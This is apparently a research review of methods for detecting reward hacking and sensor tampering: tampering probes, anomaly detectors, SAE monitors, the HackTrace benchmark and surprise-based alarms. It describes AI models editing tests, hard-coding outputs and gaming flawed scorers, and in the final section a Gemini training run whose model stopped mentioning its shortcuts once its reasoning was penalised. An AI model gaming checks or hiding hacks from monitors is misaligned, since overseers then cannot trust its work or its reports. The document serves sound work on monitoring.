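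Roger and colleagues tested several ways to build a detector without labelled fakes. The simplest was to train on the trusted set and hope that the model learned the outcome rather than the measurements. Another method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses attempts that fooled only some of the sensors. If the robot's own camera shows a clean floor while the doorway camera shows dirt, someone has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then tested whether it also recognised tampering that had fooled every sensor.

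Another probe, for "dirtiness", learned to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted set. It works if the fakes look stranger than the real successes. A further method first removes the information that all measurements are positive. If $\hat d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, between the average activations for overall success and for failure, each activation $h$ becomes

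$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

A probe trained on the trusted set then has to rely on some other difference, which may be the outcome itself. The last method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model but leaves out part of the untrusted data when training it to predict overall success.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's summary says these methods came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but another passage says none did. On stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked fakes above real successes. Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on text properties, as did the dirtiness probe. On function correctness, nothing beat the simplest baselines.

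The task was difficult partly because the models couldn't always predict the measurements. The AUROC for predicting whether every measurement would be positive was 0.93 on diamonds and 0.91 on stories, but only 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness. The last two datasets also contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. The lack of such evidence matters for the cleaning robot because its reward is a single yes or no, which can't be inconsistent with itself. The evidence probe would therefore need the full video or a second sensor.

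People designed the tampering in these datasets, and no agent had learned to evade a detector. The benchmarks therefore test whether a detector can generalise from trusted examples, under fairly easy conditions.

### Looking for an unfamiliar way of working

EleutherAI, a research group, later ran a related test with more precise results. It trained the language model Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained others, such as Bob. The detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to recognise Bob-type behaviour on hard questions with new names.

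The best detector that could judge each answer as it arrived used the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. The average AUROC was 0.87. A method that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test answers reached 0.94.

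These averages combine near-perfect scores on most datasets with poor ones on a few. In a set of science questions, over 95% of the easy training statements were true and over 95% of the hard test statements were false, so normal answers to hard questions would already look unusual. A similar problem would arise whenever a cleaning robot moved to a new house, because the distance measures unfamiliarity. A real success in an unfamiliar room could be further from the trusted data than a covered lens in a familiar one.

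This approach meets the central condition of the vault problem because it needs no labelled fakes. But the unreliable behaviour in these tests was a single, consistent pattern that the researchers had trained into the model. The tests also didn't include a sensor that reported success for both real and faked successes.

### A monitor built from sparse autoencoders

Labelled examples make detection much easier. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two adapters for each of three open models (Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. They trained one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit flawed scoring rules.

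A sparse autoencoder at each monitored layer converted the activations into features, and a linear classifier used these features to estimate the probability that the activations came from the reward-hacking adapter. The monitor averaged the estimates over the words and layers and flagged the answer if the average was at least 0.5.

The researchers then tested adapters trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, which the monitor had never processed. They compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of hacks caught. The F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on these adapters. But high F1 scores are easy to get when hacks are common. If 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

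The timing of the signal varied by model. In Llama it was strongest early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon it rose late for adapters trained on little reward-hacking data and was steadier for the others. An early signal doesn't necessarily predict a hack, because the training labels recorded only which adapter had produced the text. The classifier could have learned differences in style between the two adapters and detected those before the model began to hack.

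### HackTrace

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labelled each attempt by what it did. They had Qwen3-8B solve competitive programming problems in up to three turns, with test results after each. The model could edit both its solution and the visible tests in one version of the task, but only its solution in the other. Hidden tests helped establish whether the solution worked.

The dataset contains 173,561 attempts. GPT-5.4 checked most of them for edited tests, hard-coded outputs and similar shortcuts, while a rule labelled the rest as honest. A human auditor, helped by a language model, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305. The detectors were trained on 375 problems and tested on 315 new ones. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem, so a detector can't score well just by recognising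 problems where shortcuts are common.

The main activation-based version of the detector scores each generated token (a word or part of a word) using the activations in two layers. It then averages the eight highest scores, so a brief shortcut in a long answer still counts.

| Detector | All new problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
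| Activations only | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Activations after asking whether the answer was truthful | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

The high overall score of 0.997 is only partly due to the activations. A simple classifier that reads the finished files does about as well as one that uses the activations alone, because an edited test is easy to spot. The activations help more when the tests are read-only and the shortcut has to be inside the solution.

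One result comes close to the fault-feature test. Among read-only attempts that passed the visible tests, and so had the same observed result, the activation detector scored 0.993, so it must be using something other than the test result. That could be a representation of cheating or of the code the model is writing, such as a list of expected outputs. The training data covered the same kinds of shortcut as the test data, so the score doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new kind. Jiang and colleagues also did not alter the activations to see whether the model would stop cheating, as Anthropic did when it steered against grader awareness.

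When the researchers labelled only successful exploits as positive examples, three versions of HackTrace scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts with editable tests. Labelling all attempts as positive raised the scores to between 0.96 and 1.00. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempted shortcuts in the editable-test part of the training data had succeeded, so a detector trained on the first set of labels learned that an edited test was usually a negative example.

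The original instructions told the model to pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version also said that hard-coding was acceptable. The team removed this encouragement and applied the same detectors without retraining them. With read-only tests, shortcuts fell to 37 in 4,000 attempts. The activation detector caught 73% of them and flagged about 0.1% of honest attempts. With editable tests, the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts. At the same threshold, the detector caught 82% of these but flagged 3.0% of honest attempts.

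The signal was often present before the model finished writing:

| Share of the final turn written | All new problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

These scores measure progress through the turn, not the time left before the shortcut, so the model may already have written the shortcut by the 75% mark. The activations also carry information from earlier turns, so an early warning in the third turn may reflect a test that the model edited in the second.

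HackTrace works because someone could inspect the files and label the shortcuts, so it is useful for catching known kinds of cheating quickly, at about 8 milliseconds per check. The vault problem concerns cases where such inspection fails.

### Detection by surprise

A world model's surprise at a new observation can also serve as a warning, without any labels. Zollicoffer measures surprise in DreamerV3 with the KL divergence term in the model's training loss, which compares the latent code before and after the observation arrives. If an agent has several sensors, the method looks for the combination that gives the least surprise and ignores the others. With a single camera, it measures how badly the model reconstructs the image. If the error exceeds a threshold, the agent rejects the image and acts on the model's prediction instead. Training with randomly missing sensors prepares the agent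 to act without the rejected inputs.

The tests used simulated driving and robot navigation. During evaluation, the researchers added disturbances such as glare, blocked views, jitter and delays without telling the agent, though at least one sensor always remained unaffected. Surprise grew with the strength of the noise, and agents that used surprise to select sensors generally kept more of their normal performance.

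A cover on the cleaning robot's lens would cause the same kind of surprise the first time. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to the code for a dark frame, and the encoder is certain of that code once the frame arrives. The surprise is then

$$-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$$

If the robot keeps covering the lens and training on the results, the surprise falls to about 1, the lower limit in DreamerV3's loss. In this example, that corresponds to a probability of about 0.37. An alarm set at 3 would have gone off the first time the robot covered the lens but not the later times, even though the floor is just as dirty.

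Choosing the least surprising sensors could then make matters worse. A dark frame is easier to predict than a view of a busy room, so the robot might start choosing its covered camera over the working one in the doorway. Freezing a copy of the world model before the robot finds the fault would preserve the alarm, but the copy would also continue to raise it for new furniture, and someone would have to know that the copy's training data was clean.

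Sensors that are wrong in the same way cause a similar problem. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes tests with falsified readings of pedestrian traffic. When the false readings agreed with one another, detectors that looked only for statistical irregularities became much less accurate. Every method was also slow to detect a bias that grew over thirty days, because the error in any one hour was smaller than normal variation. A robot that covered its lens a little more each day might go undetected for the same reason.

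### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if sensor faults are rarely exploited. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 exploits a fault, and that a detector catches 95% of these episodes while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 exploits, of which it catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest episodes. The probability that an alert is correct is

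$$P(\text{exploit}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{95}{95+999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%.

The best version of HackTrace would face the same difficulty. It caught 99% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts. On the main test set, where about a fifth of attempts were shortcuts, roughly 96% of its alerts would be correct. If only 1 attempt in 1,000 were a shortcut, the same error rates would again make only 9% of alerts correct, because there would be far more honest attempts for every shortcut.

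When exploits are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the AUC. If 1 in 1,000 cases were a shortcut, roughly 40% of the activation detector's alerts would be correct at the rates from the neutral read-only prompt, compared with under 3% at the rates from the neutral editable prompt. The 40% figure is rough because it depends on only a handful of false alarms.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Applying another detector with the same 95% and 1% rates to the 1,094 alerts would leave about 90 exploits and 10 false alarms. Two probes of the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so inspecting the floor would be a better second check. Exploitation is hardest to detect when it is rare. If a robot began covering its lens in every episode, the share of flagged episodes would jump from about 1%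 to 95%, which would reveal the problem even if no single alert could be trusted.

### When training changes what a monitor can detect

Training against a detector can make it less reliable. Google observed this with written reasoning, which people also use to monitor models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

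Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail about a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, so a monitor that counted suspicious phrases would have recorded an improvement. However, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

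In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's output still included mentions of hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the lack of mentions in the other run.
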